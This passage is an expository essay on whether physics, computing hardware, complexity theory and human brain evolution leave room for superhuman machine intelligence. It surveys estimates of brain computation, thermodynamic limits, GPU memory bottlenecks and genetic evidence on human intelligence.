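Beating people at every task gets harder as the list of tasks grows. If a machine had a 95 per cent chance of beating people at each of 100 unrelated tasks, it would have only about a 0.6 per cent chance of winning all 100. On average, though, it would win 95, which most people would consider superhuman intelligence.

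One system might be that good at so many things if engineers combined specialists, using a program that sends each task to the machine that is best at it. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend this approach, and note that some AI models already send different queries to different parts of themselves. Kelly might say that this is many minds and not one, but the distinction would matter little to a person competing with it for a job. Combining specialists is harder when a single task needs several abilities at once. For example, a negotiator has to understand the contract, notice when the other side is bluffing and decide what to offer, all in the same conversation.

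*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay by a blogger called Kaura, replies to Kelly and Hoel. Kaura accepts that no mind can be perfect at everything, but argues that many of the trade-offs in human thinking come from being an animal. Besides reasoning, a human brain has to cope with a constant shortage of energy, keep its cells alive and help a person get along with a group. A machine could give up abilities that only animals need and use the resources for reasoning. It could also switch ways of thinking on and off as a task required, whereas a person cannot choose to have a worse memory for an afternoon in order to be more creative.

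Kaura also argues that if improving one mental ability usually weakened another, people with better memories would tend to be worse at other things, but abilities tend to rise together. This is weaker evidence against trade-offs than it seems. People with bigger houses also tend to have more expensive cars, although anyone with a fixed income has to spend less on one to spend more on the other. Similarly, some people may have healthier or more efficient brains.

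Kaura thinks human civilisation comes fairly close to Hoel's imaginary organism. Tardigrades can survive disasters that would kill us, but people can remove every tardigrade from a square kilometre if they want to, and tardigrades can't do the same to people. For many purposes, the abilities that matter are those that help a mind predict and change the world. Nobody knows exactly which abilities those are, but a measure of intelligence can leave out the millions of puzzles that matter to neither people nor machines.

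### Universal explainers

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, David Deutsch, who helped found the theory of quantum computing, calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can come to understand anything that can be understood. In his view, another mind might think faster or remember more, but it could not understand anything that would always be beyond us.

Deutsch draws an analogy with computers. Early calculating machines could each do only a fixed set of tasks. Then engineers built universal computers, which can run any program that any other computer can, so a phone can compute everything a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory. No improvement can add to the range of things a universal computer can compute. Deutsch thinks something similar happened when humans evolved. Other animals rely on knowledge built into their genes, while people can create new explanations,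 and he sees no higher level beyond that. People can make up for their limited speed and memory with pencils, books and computers.

The universality of computers isn't enough to prove that people can understand everything that can be explained. A phone is a universal computer, but it can't explain anything without the right program. So Deutsch also needs to show that people already have a program that can produce every possible explanation. He argues that if part of the world were forever beyond human understanding, it would be no different from magic. Many scientists share his confidence that the world can be explained, but it could be explicable to some minds and still too complicated for ours. A person could follow every step of a machine's reasoning by hand without understanding why the answer was right.

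Even if Deutsch is right, minds with the same range in principle can differ enormously in practice. Suppose a computer does a billion simple operations a second and a person with a pencil does one. The person would need about 32 years, without sleep, to reproduce one second of the computer's work, and about 2.7 million years to reproduce a day of it. Kelly makes the same objection to people who expect computers to think like humans on the grounds that all computation is equivalent. He says this equivalence holds only with unlimited time and memory, and that in the real world time can be a matter of life and death.

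The phrase "speed and memory" also covers more than better hardware. Suppose two identical computers each sort a million names. One repeatedly searches the remaining list for the next name, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. The other sorts short lists and merges them, which takes about 20 million. The better method makes the second computer finish about 25,000 times sooner. A machine might similarly surpass people by finding better ways to think.

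Deutsch could reply that people can learn any better method once someone explains it. That would make them more capable, but to keep up they would have to learn new methods as fast as the machine found them, and they would still be slower at using those methods. If a machine designs in a week a drug that would have taken a team of chemists 40 years, the chemists may eventually understand everything it did. But Bostrom's definition of a quality superintelligence only requires a mind to do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, so such a mind could exist even if Deutsch is right about what people can understand.

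## How much room the laws of physics leave

Deutsch accepts that another mind might think faster or remember more than a human one. Physics gives some idea of how much faster, because brains and computers both need energy to process information and time to transmit it. How far a brain falls short of the physical limits depends on which limit is used and what counts as a step of computation.

### The price of erasing a bit

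In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least energy it takes to erase a bit, the smallest unit of information, which is either 0 or 1. Suppose a memory cell could hold either value and a computer resets it to 0. The cell now has one possible state where it used to have two. Total disorder can't fall, according to the second law of thermodynamics, so the surroundings have to become more disordered, which they do by absorbing heat. The least possible amount is

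E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, this comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which is enough for at most 20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

A colder computer would use less energy for each erasure, but even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved to pump the heat out to surroundings at body temperature. Faster erasure also takes more energy. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested Landauer's result with a microscopic glass bead that a laser held in one of two positions. The heat released came close to the minimum only when each erasure took many seconds, far too slow for a useful computer.

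### How much computing would match a brain?

A brain's computing power has to be estimated. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and tried several ways of estimating how much computing power would be enough to do everything a brain does. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers.

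The method Carlsmith trusts most starts by counting signals. A brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between them. If a neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ pulses arrive at synapses every second. Simple models of a pulse's effect need about 1 FLOP per pulse, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated, so processing the pulses takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. Working out whether each neuron fires takes a similar amount. Learning is harder to estimate because neuroscientists have no agreed model of it, but several of the experts thought it would roughly double the total.

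Other methods give a wider spread. Scaling up from models of the retina gives 10¹² to 10²⁰, and one very detailed model of a single neuron could imply 10²¹ for the whole brain. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and less than 10 per cent likely that more than 10²¹ is needed. Later informal estimates haven't changed the central estimate much. Jacob Cannell, a blogger who writes about AI and neuroscience, puts it nearer 10¹⁴.

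Carlsmith warns that people who expected low numbers may have been more likely to talk to him. His figures also don't measure what a brain does. He compares the exercise to counting the bricks in the only bridge over a river. If the bridge has 100,000 bricks, that many is enough, but a better builder might need far fewer.

We can't compare these figures directly with Landauer's limit, because a FLOP erases more than one bit. Adding 3 and 5 gives 8, but so does adding 2 and 6, so a computer that keeps only the 8 has lost information about what it added. If two 8-bit numbers go in and one 8-bit number comes out, the computer has lost 8 bits. Dividing 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second by 8 gives about 10²¹ operations a second. Real chips build each multiplication out of many smaller steps that also discard bits, and Carlsmith estimates that such circuits could do at most about 10¹⁹ operations a second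 on 20 watts.

This table shows how many times higher each ceiling is than the amount of computing that might match a brain:

| FLOP a second to match a brain | Ceiling of 10²¹ (8-bit operations) | Ceiling of 10¹⁹ (existing circuit designs) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 100 million | 1 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10,000 | 100 |

An ideal computer running on the same power as the brain could do at least 100 times the arithmetic needed to match the brain, unless the amount needed is above Carlsmith's main range.

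Even these limits aren't absolute. A computer that adds 3 and 5 and keeps the 3 along with the 8 can recover the 5 by subtraction, so it hasn't erased any information and Landauer's minimum doesn't apply. In theory, machines that work this way could do arbitrarily long calculations with very few erasures, though engineers have built only small experimental ones. For the same reason, Carlsmith doesn't think Landauer's limit strictly caps how much computing it might take to match a brain, which may not be doing anything that resembles a FLOP.

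### Speed

The fastest axons carry pulses at about 120 metres a second, and light travels 2.5 million times faster. A pulse on one of these axons takes about 1.25 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light covers 375 kilometres in that time, so a machine that sent its signals as light could be wider than Switzerland without having longer delays than a brain.

Neurons also switch slowly. They rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, while a computer processor goes through several billion cycles, roughly ten million times as many. A brain makes up for its slow parts by using billions of them at once, so a processor doesn't think ten million times faster. Carlsmith's central guess for one second of brain activity is 10¹⁵ operations. A processor that did 3 billion operations a second, one after another, would need almost four days to get through them. To turn faster parts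 into faster thought, a machine needs an enormous number of them and a way to keep them all supplied with data.

Some bounds are much higher still. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann calculated that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10⁵⁰ bits a second. In 2000 the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" could do about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, but it would have to convert all its mass into energy and run at hundreds of millions of degrees. We can learn almost nothing about minds from limits this remote, since they would be the same even if humans were already the best thinkers anyone could build.

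### Is the brain already near a practical limit?

Cannell thinks comparisons with Landauer's minimum make the brain look far more wasteful than it is. In *Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know* (2022), he argued that the brain does nearly as well as any device could on the same energy budget, once we count the energy that reliability and wiring require.

If 10¹⁴ pulses arrive at synapses every second and the brain uses 20 joules in that time, each pulse uses 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about 70 million times Landauer's minimum. Someone might object to this comparison because a switch that relied on only Landauer's minimum to hold its position would be useless. Random heat motion pushes a switch over an energy barrier of height E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT) at each attempt. If the barrier is only kT ln 2, which is Landauer's minimum, the probability is one in two. Reducing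 it to one in 10¹⁵ requires a barrier about 50 times higher.

Precision takes even more energy. A synapse's effect can be stronger or weaker, and it depends on charged particles that move partly at random. The random error in a count of N particles is about 1/√N of the total, so an accuracy of 1 per cent takes about 10,000 particles. If each particle requires at least Landauer's minimum energy, the gap of 70 million shrinks to about 7,000. The brain also uses energy for every millimetre a pulse travels along an axon, and Cannell thinks this accounts for a large part of the remaining energy use.

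The blogger DaemonicSigil disputed this conclusion in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), and the physics does leave room for doubt. A reliable switch needs a high energy barrier, but a machine doesn't have to waste the barrier's full energy each time it uses the switch. It can lower the barrier slowly and recover most of the energy, much as Bérut's group got close to the minimum by working slowly. Sending a bit over a given distance doesn't take a fixed amount of energy either. Light in a good optical fibre loses only about half its energy in 15 kilometres. But devices that produce and detect light are much bulkier than synapses, and slow switches give up the speed that makes machines attractive. Cannell's case is therefore stronger as a claim about devices of roughly the brain's size, speed and energy use than as a claim about what physics allows.

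*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* was written partly to answer DaemonicSigil. It argues against "foom", the idea that a machine could go from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours. If the brain is already near a practical limit of efficiency, a machine can't become a million times more capable overnight just by finding a much less wasteful way to use the same chips.

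The brain's energy efficiency matters much less to whether superhuman machines are possible. Even if Cannell is completely right and no machine can ever get more thinking out of a joule than a brain does, a machine that used 20 kilowatts could still do as much thinking as 1,000 brains.

### Computers that wait for data

In the same December 2025 essay in which he says pregnancy caps the size of human brains, Dettmers argues that people who expect superhuman machines pay too much attention to arithmetic. A computer also has to move data between different places, and smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient much faster than they do this movement. Chips have several levels of cache, or fast memory, all built with the same technology. The larger ones are slower mainly because their data have further to travel. Memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip, and Dettmers says a manufacturer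 could easily add far more arithmetic units but couldn't supply them with data.

According to Nvidia, its B200, an AI processor that reached customers around the start of 2025, can do about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers but can fetch only 8 × 10¹² bytes a second from its main memory. To stay busy, it has to do about 280 operations on every byte it fetches. When a language model writes one word for one user, it uses each of its stored numbers for one multiplication and one addition. Each number takes two bytes, so the chip does only one operation per byte, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time. If the chip serves several hundred users at once, it can use each number for all of them before fetching the next. Dettmers points out that this makes large models cheap to run only for companies with many customers.

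Dettmers thinks GPUs, the type of chip that most AI runs on, "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018". He attributes later gains to features that manufacturers can add only once, such as storing numbers in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 halves the data twice. At most two more halvings are possible, down to one bit, and Dettmers expects the drawbacks of even those to cancel out the gains. He expects improvements in how engineers link chips together to run out by 2026 or 2027.

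The date is too early. Carlsmith's report lists Nvidia's 2017 V100 at about 10¹⁴ operations a second and $10,000. The B200 does roughly 18 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the V100 and fetches data about nine times as fast. Even if the B200 costs four times as much, it provides more than four times the arithmetic per dollar and about twice the data movement. But arithmetic has improved about twice as much as data movement, as Dettmers says it should.

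Dan Fu, who leads the team that writes low-level GPU programs at the company Together AI, replied within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his answer. Large training runs often use only about 20 per cent of the arithmetic their chips could do, and the share is often below 10 per cent when a finished model answers users. Fu thinks better software, designed together with the chips, can recover much of the unused capacity. He also calls models a "lagging indicator", because the ones people were using had been trained on older hardware. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, supports this point. When it came out, no laboratory had finished a large training run on the GB200 NVL72, a rack that links 72 of Nvidia's newer GPUs, because the software was immature and the racks weren't reliable enough.

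The low utilisation helps Fu's case less than it may seem, because Dettmers's argument predicts that chips will wait for data. Programmers can use the idle 80 per cent only if they find ways to move less data, and even full utilisation would multiply the useful arithmetic by only five. Dettmers believes each equal step of progress takes several times as much computing as the one before. If a step takes ten times as much, a factor of five is worth about 0.7 of a step. Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis and, like Fu, makes his living from this industry, is more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he argues that designing models, software and chips together can turn many small gains into a factor of 100, which would be worth two steps.

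Dettmers and Fu debated the question in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers again stressed the "von Neumann bottleneck". In an ordinary computer, the processor and memory are separate, and all data must pass through the connection between them. This bottleneck results from the computer's design rather than a law of nature. One of the experts Carlsmith consulted pointed out that brains largely avoid it by storing memories in the same synapses that process signals. A chip that did the same might avoid much of the problem, but nobody has made one that can replace GPUs for training large models.

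In December 2025 Dettmers wrote that there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". Two years would run to December 2027, so in October 2026 it was too soon to say that he was wrong. Models had improved a good deal during 2026, but that alone doesn't settle the matter, because developers were improving their training methods as well as using more computing power. Builders weren't acting as if scaling were about to end. SemiAnalysis forecast that data centres would add 50 gigawatts in 2027, enough to power 2.5 billion human brains. That is consistent with Dettmers's claim, which was that companies would soon get too little for their money, not that they would stop spending.

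His limits are also far from the ones physics sets. The B200 uses about 1,000 watts, or roughly 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. By the same reasoning as for 8-bit numbers, an operation on 16-bit numbers loses 16 bits, for which Landauer's minimum is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The chip uses about nine million times that. If progress stops soon, it will be because engineers don't know how to get closer to the physical limit, or can't afford to.

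### Problems that stay hard

A machine could have plenty of energy and very fast parts and still fail because a problem takes too many steps. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if, for every method of solving it, the worst-case number of steps grows explosively with the problem's size, for example by doubling with each added item. Some researchers think creating a human-like mind is intractable in this sense.

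In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues accept that a machine with human-like cognition is possible in principle, but conclude that nobody will get one by learning from data. They imagine an engineer with an ideal learning method and perfect data, who can collect examples of situations and of how people behave in them. She has to find a program of limited length that behaves like a person in new situations, but only noticeably more often than a program that acts at random. They prove that a method that could always do this in a reasonable time would also give fast solutions to a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

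Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He objected that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about how situations and behaviour are distributed. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and take into account that every learning system finds some patterns more easily than others.

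This is a serious objection, because a class of problems can be hard even when many of its members are easy. As far as anyone knows, Sudoku is intractable in this sense if the grid can be any size, but people regularly solve the ones in newspapers. The engineer's method has to work for every pattern of behaviour that some short program could produce, including patterns as scrambled as a secret code. Human behaviour is only one pattern, and it has a lot of structure. People who get hungry usually look for food, and most sentences follow grammatical rules. As with the No Free Lunch theorem, we can infer little about the cases that arise in our world from a result about all possible cases.

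Children are also evidence that someone can learn to behave like a human from a limited number of examples. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that children start with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. But engineers can give a machine a head start too, and the proof doesn't show that the task is intractable with one. In any case, a superhuman machine wouldn't have to behave like a person.

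People face the same hard problems as machines. The person who draws up a large hospital's rota can't find the best possible timetable, and perhaps no computer could either. That person settles for a timetable that works, so a machine would only have to find a better one to outperform them. Fox argues that no machine can compute anything a Turing machine can't, but adds that an intelligent machine could still find ways to solve some problems in fewer steps. A quantum computer, for example, can factor large numbers efficiently.

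Complexity limits how much a machine gains from extra computing alone. Suppose a machine can do a million times as many steps as a brain. If the steps needed rise in proportion to the size of a problem, it can handle problems a million times larger, and if they rise with the square of the size, a thousand times larger. But if the steps double with each extra item, it can handle only 20 more items, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A planner who could handle at most 50 items by trying every combination could handle 70 with the extra computing. To do much better, the machine would need a method that doesn't try every combination.

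### From more computing to more intelligence

The supercomputer Fugaku, which started running in Japan in 2020, could do about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. On Carlsmith's central guess, that is enough for 400 brains, but nobody had a program that could make it think like even one. Carlsmith says repeatedly that his figures assume such a program, which may be extremely hard to create. Finding a program can also take far more computing than running it. ResNet-152, a neural network that recognises images, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture, but its developers used about 10¹⁹ to train it, a billion times as many.

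The gap between the brain's computing power and the limits set by physics is good evidence that physics permits better minds, but it doesn't show that a mind with more computing power will be more intelligent. More computing power would speed up a program that already thought as well as a person. It would also let people test more candidate programs, but it wouldn't guarantee that any of them was better than a human mind.

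## What brain evolution and genetics show about where humans stand

Physics allows for intelligence far beyond that of the human brain, but we can't learn from physics why human intelligence stopped increasing where it did, or whether it has stopped. Fossils, animal brains and genes are better evidence on those questions, and they could support any of three possibilities.

Humans may be at a local peak of intelligence, where no small genetic change would make people cleverer. Or intelligence may still be rising as selection spreads small changes that increase it. A third possibility is that such changes exist but don't spread, for example because they require too much food or because new harmful mutations appear as fast as selection removes the old ones.

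### A scaled-up primate brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates the number of neurons in a brain by dissolving it into a soup of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in small samples. Her group found about 86 billion neurons in the average human brain, fewer than the traditional round figure of 100 billion.

An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a person's. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, examined one to see whether humans still had more neurons. The elephant brain had 257 billion neurons, but 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The rest of the brain had only 6 billion. The human cortex alone has 12 to 16 billion, compared with 6 to 11 billion in whales and elephants, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional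 properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

Other researchers have got very different numbers for whales. In 2014 Mortensen and colleagues counted neurons in thin slices of tissue and estimated that a long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion in its cortex. If that is right, the number of cortical neurons can't fully explain why people are cleverer than whales. Brain size relative to body size is no better an explanation. Capuchin monkeys rank above gorillas by that measure, but *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that their cognitive abilities don't follow the same order.

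In *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues report that the human brain fits every scaling rule they have found for primates. It has the expected mass for its number of neurons and the expected amounts of grey and white matter. The share of its neurons in the cortex is also ordinary, and some other primates have a higher share. Humans stand out only in their total number of neurons, which is about three times that of gorillas and orangutans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors reached that number because they overcame the energy limits that still constrain the other great apes.

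Humans are further along the same line as other primates, and nothing in the neuron counts suggests that the line ends with us. This is mild evidence that food supply limits the lineage and that humans are not at a peak. It is only mild because the rules relate neurons to brain mass and volume, and the benefit of extra neurons for thinking could level off without changing that relation.

### Clever animals that went no further

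Fairly high intelligence has evolved several times. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* (Arold, 2021) reviews evidence that elephants, whales and dolphins, capuchins and some birds independently evolved abilities much like those of apes, including play, altruism and a grasp of abstract number. Ornithologists have recorded more than 120 cases of tool use in 104 species of bird. Some birds with brains that weigh less than 10 grams can remember particular past events and predict what other birds will do. Octopuses, which are much more distantly related to apes, evolved their intelligence by expanding a handful of gene families that other invertebrates also have.

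Arold claims that all these lineages then stagnated below the human level, often for many millions of years. This is hard to check because behaviour leaves few fossils. Dolphins are probably the best example. Fossil skulls that Lori Marino and colleagues measured in 2004 suggest that the ancestors of modern dolphins had very large brains for their bodies by about 15 million years ago, yet no dolphin species has developed a civilisation since.

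Shared brain anatomy can't explain why crows and apes stopped at a similar level of intelligence, since their brains have very different layouts. Arold doubts that the need for energy explains it either, because animals have many ways to get more food. He suggests that intelligence itself causes problems. Capuchins, for example, spend a lot of time on harmful games and fights, and their most common cause of death is being killed by other capuchins. Some macaques in Thailand open shellfish with stone tools so efficiently that they are running out of large shellfish, which could eventually make the tools useless.

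Either explanation implies that something keeps these animals from evolving greater intelligence. But Arold calls his own account of how humans escaped this limit speculative. He thinks their brains grew quickly while they lived at very low densities, about 10 people per 100 square kilometres, which kept the social disadvantages of intelligence small. Nobody has tested this, and a few anecdotes about monkeys can't show that the disadvantages of intelligence usually outweigh its benefits.

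In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) questions whether general intelligence helps a species survive at all. Horseshoe crabs have lasted about 450 million years, which shows that a lineage can do well without much intelligence. That is about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed, but the comparison is unfair because it sets a whole group of species against a single one. Mammals as a group are more than 200 million years old.

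Convergence therefore shows that it isn't very hard for evolution to produce the intelligence of a crow or an ape. It also gives some support to the idea that the drawbacks of greater intelligence tend to stop lineages there. But one lineage did get past that level, so whatever stopped the others was not an absolute limit.

### Growth, then a plateau

*Australopithecus*, a group of upright apes that lived in Africa from about 4 to 2 million years ago, had brains of around 450 cubic centimetres. Modern human brains average about 1,350, three times as much. If most of the growth took 3 million years, or 120,000 generations, the average gain was less than a hundredth of a cubic centimetre per generation.

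Brain size then stopped increasing. The oldest known *Homo sapiens* fossils, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old, and their brain sizes were already within the modern range. But brain shape kept changing. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018) found in *The evolution of modern human brain shape* that the brain became rounder and reached its present form only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

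This is a problem for the threshold argument, in which civilisation arrived while intelligence was still rising. Brain size had been level for almost 290,000 years, or more than 11,000 generations, before anyone farmed. People may have kept getting cleverer as their brains became better organised, and the change in shape may be a sign of that, but nobody can measure reasoning ability from the inside of a skull. The plateau is fairly strong evidence against a continuing climb in brain size, but it doesn't show whether bigger brains stopped being better or their drawbacks became too great.

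Some researchers think brains have since shrunk. DeSilva and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, analysed 985 skulls and dated a decrease to about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people in complex societies could rely on what others knew, as ants do, and so needed less brain tissue. Villmoare and Grabowski replied in 2022 that more than half of the skulls came from the past century, and only 23 from around the time of the proposed change. They reanalysed the data and found no decrease at any time since our species appeared. DeSilva's group answered in 2023 that brains had shrunk, but treated the date and the cause as open questions. If brains did shrink for the reason suggested in 2021, that would be good evidence that the energy brain tissue uses limits brain size, since brains would have shrunk as soon as people needed them less.

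### Did better brains keep paying off?

Yudkowsky draws a more optimistic conclusion from the period of growth. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argues that selection would not have kept enlarging the brain, which uses a lot of energy, for millions of years if each improvement had been worth much less than the last. He infers that the returns to better brains weren't falling sharply anywhere between the apes and us, and sees no reason for them to start falling at exactly our level.

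The inference is weaker than it looks, because the costs and benefits of a brain can change. Suppose a brain of size b brings a benefit of B × ln b and costs c × b in food and risk. The logarithm means that each extra gram helps less than the one before. Selection stops enlarging the brain when the benefit of one more gram, B/b, equals its cost, c, so the best size is

b = B/c.

If cooking halves c, and a life with more tools and more to learn raises B by half, the best brain size becomes 1.5 ÷ 0.5 = 3 times as large, even though returns diminish the whole time.

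But Yudkowsky claims only that returns weren't falling *sharply*, and the same calculation gives this some support. If the benefit of an extra gram fell with the fourth power of brain size, tripling the brain would require the ratio of B to c to rise by a factor of 3⁴ = 81, which is much harder to believe than a factor of three. His inference also concerns the increase in brain size from apes to humans. The plateau is the best evidence about what happened at the end of that increase, and it suggests that a larger brain no longer brought a net benefit.

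In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (2018), Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner used a model to study why humans evolved large brains. In the model, a female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body as she grows up. A bigger brain lets her learn more skills for getting food. They varied the problems she faced until the model produced brains and bodies of human size. The best match was a mixture of 60 per cent problems that a person faces alone against nature, such as finding food, 30 per cent problems that people face together against nature, and 10 per cent competition between groups. Competition between individuals did not improve the match. Cooperation tended to make brains smaller, because people could rely on the brains of others.

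These percentages depend on the model's assumptions about how skills turn into food, and they don't measure how our ancestors spent their time. In 2024 González-Forero published a larger model in which brains tripled without direct selection for brain size. Selection acted on fertility, and brain size rose because the two traits had become linked during development. If something like this happened, brain growth is even weaker evidence of how much each increase improved thinking.

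Joseph Henrich explains human success by knowledge that builds up over generations until no individual could have invented it all, which leaves a smaller role for bigger brains. European explorers repeatedly starved in places where local people lived well, because human brains weren't enough without the right knowledge. *Limits to Learning* cites Arctic expeditions that failed because their members didn't know how to build igloos, make suitable clothes or hunt the local animals, all of which the Inuit knew.

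A 2007 experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues fits this account. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. Both groups got about 68 per cent right on problems about space, quantity and cause. On social problems, which included learning a solution by watching someone else, the children got about 74 per cent right and the chimpanzees about half that. The children still had years of development ahead of them, so the experiment doesn't show that adult humans and chimpanzees reason equally well about the physical world.

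*Limits to Learning* goes too far in concluding that the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans is "small to none". Chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn to talk or do arithmetic, although they have the same teachers as a child. Something about the human brain makes it much better at absorbing culture. A larger brain is also more useful to an animal with more to learn, so culture would raise B in the formula above. Yudkowsky and Henrich could both be partly right, but if culture produced much of the gap in ability between apes and people, the extra brain tissue achieved far less by itself than the gap suggests.

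### Why people still differ

Twin studies typically attribute about half or more of the variation in adult intelligence test scores within a population to genetic differences. If selection had brought humans to a peak and fixed the best version of every gene, genes would no longer contribute to this variation.

That share, which geneticists call heritability, can change even when the genes don't. If genes and upbringing each contribute 50 units of variation, heritability is 50 per cent. If better schools halve the variation from upbringing, it rises to 50 ÷ 75, or about 67 per cent. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2021) argue in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability* that heritability depends on culture, which can hide, reveal or reverse the effect of a gene. Glasses, for example, hide the effect of genes for short sight on how well pupils can read a blackboard.

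The exact figure matters little here, because as long as it is clearly above zero, some small genetic changes would make the average person cleverer. This is the strongest piece of evidence against the idea that human intelligence is at a local peak. But we still have to explain why selection hasn't already made those changes universal.

Mutation is one explanation. Selection removes a mildly harmful mutation only slowly, and new ones keep appearing. The two processes balance when the mutation's frequency is roughly the mutation rate divided by the damage to fitness. Suppose each gene suffers a harmful mutation once in 100,000 copies per generation, and a carrier loses 0.1 per cent of fitness. The frequency settles at

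0.00001 ÷ 0.001 = 0.01,

or 1 per cent. If 5,000 genes affect the brain and everyone has two copies of each, the average person carries 5,000 × 2 × 0.01 = 100 such mutations. The standard deviation, which measures the typical spread around the average, is √100 = 10.

Someone with none of these mutations would be 10 standard deviations above average, if all the mutations did equal damage and their effects added up. The luckiest of 8 billion people would be only about six standard deviations above average. On these assumptions, removing each mutation would be an improvement, and removing them all would put someone well above every living person, but selection can't clear them all because new ones keep arising. Penke, Denissen and Miller proposed in *The Evolutionary Genetics of Personality* (2007) that this balance between mutation and selection explains most of the inherited variation in general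 intelligence. The physicist Stephen Hsu argued in 2014 that a person with the best version of every relevant gene would be far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

The figure of 10 is only a rough estimate. Breeders have changed some traits of maize and chickens by much more than 10 standard deviations, but this often harmed health or fertility. The effects of hundreds of changes to a brain might also stop adding up long before all of them were made.

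Selection may also keep changing direction. If a variant helps in one millennium and harms in the next, it may never become universal or disappear. Trade-offs can preserve variation too. Arold gives the example of the huntingtin gene, which contains a short repeated sequence. More repeats make the gene better at promoting an early stage of brain development, but too many cause Huntington's disease. Geneticists have found both rare, damaging mutations and thousands of common variants with tiny effects on test scores, so more than one explanation is probably right. Mutation and trade-offs both imply that human intelligence stays roughly where it is, while changing selection implies that it sometimes rises and sometimes falls.

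### Ten thousand years of selection

Geneticists can now look for this directly by comparing the DNA of people who lived at different times. For decades, most of them thought selection had little effect on recent human evolution because very few new mutations had spread to everyone. In an interview transcribed in StationLM's *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution* (2026), the Harvard geneticist David Reich describes the older view that humans reached "some kind of optimum" a few hundred thousand years ago.

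*Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026), a study from Reich's laboratory, found much more selection than that. The team examined 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, who lived over a span of 18,000 years, and 6,438 modern people. The main difficulty is migration, because the arrival of a new group changes the frequency of almost every variant at once. The team therefore measured how closely every individual was related to every other, then tested whether knowing when people lived helped predict which variants they had, beyond what their relatedness already predicted. Reich compares the method to watching many small islands between waves of migration. If the same variant becomes slightly more common on all of them, chance is an unlikely explanation.

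The team found 479 places in the genome that they judged more than 99 per cent likely to have been under selection, but steady selection in one direction accounted for only about 2 per cent of all changes in the frequency of genetic variants. The number of places depends heavily on the method and the sample. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) tested 7,244 people from five regions, analysing each region separately, and found 31 clear signals of selection.

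Single variants affect intelligence too little to be detected this way, so Akbari and colleagues also used polygenic scores. A polygenic score adds up many variants, each weighted by how strongly it correlates with a trait in people today. The score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years, with a standard error of 0.12. The score for years of schooling rose by 0.63. Most of the change happened more than 2,000 years ago, and after that the trend fell towards zero.

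The result for schooling held up when the team took the weights from studies in another part of the world, where the history of migration was unrelated. It also appeared, but only weakly, when they used studies that compare members of the same family, which rule out most effects of social background.

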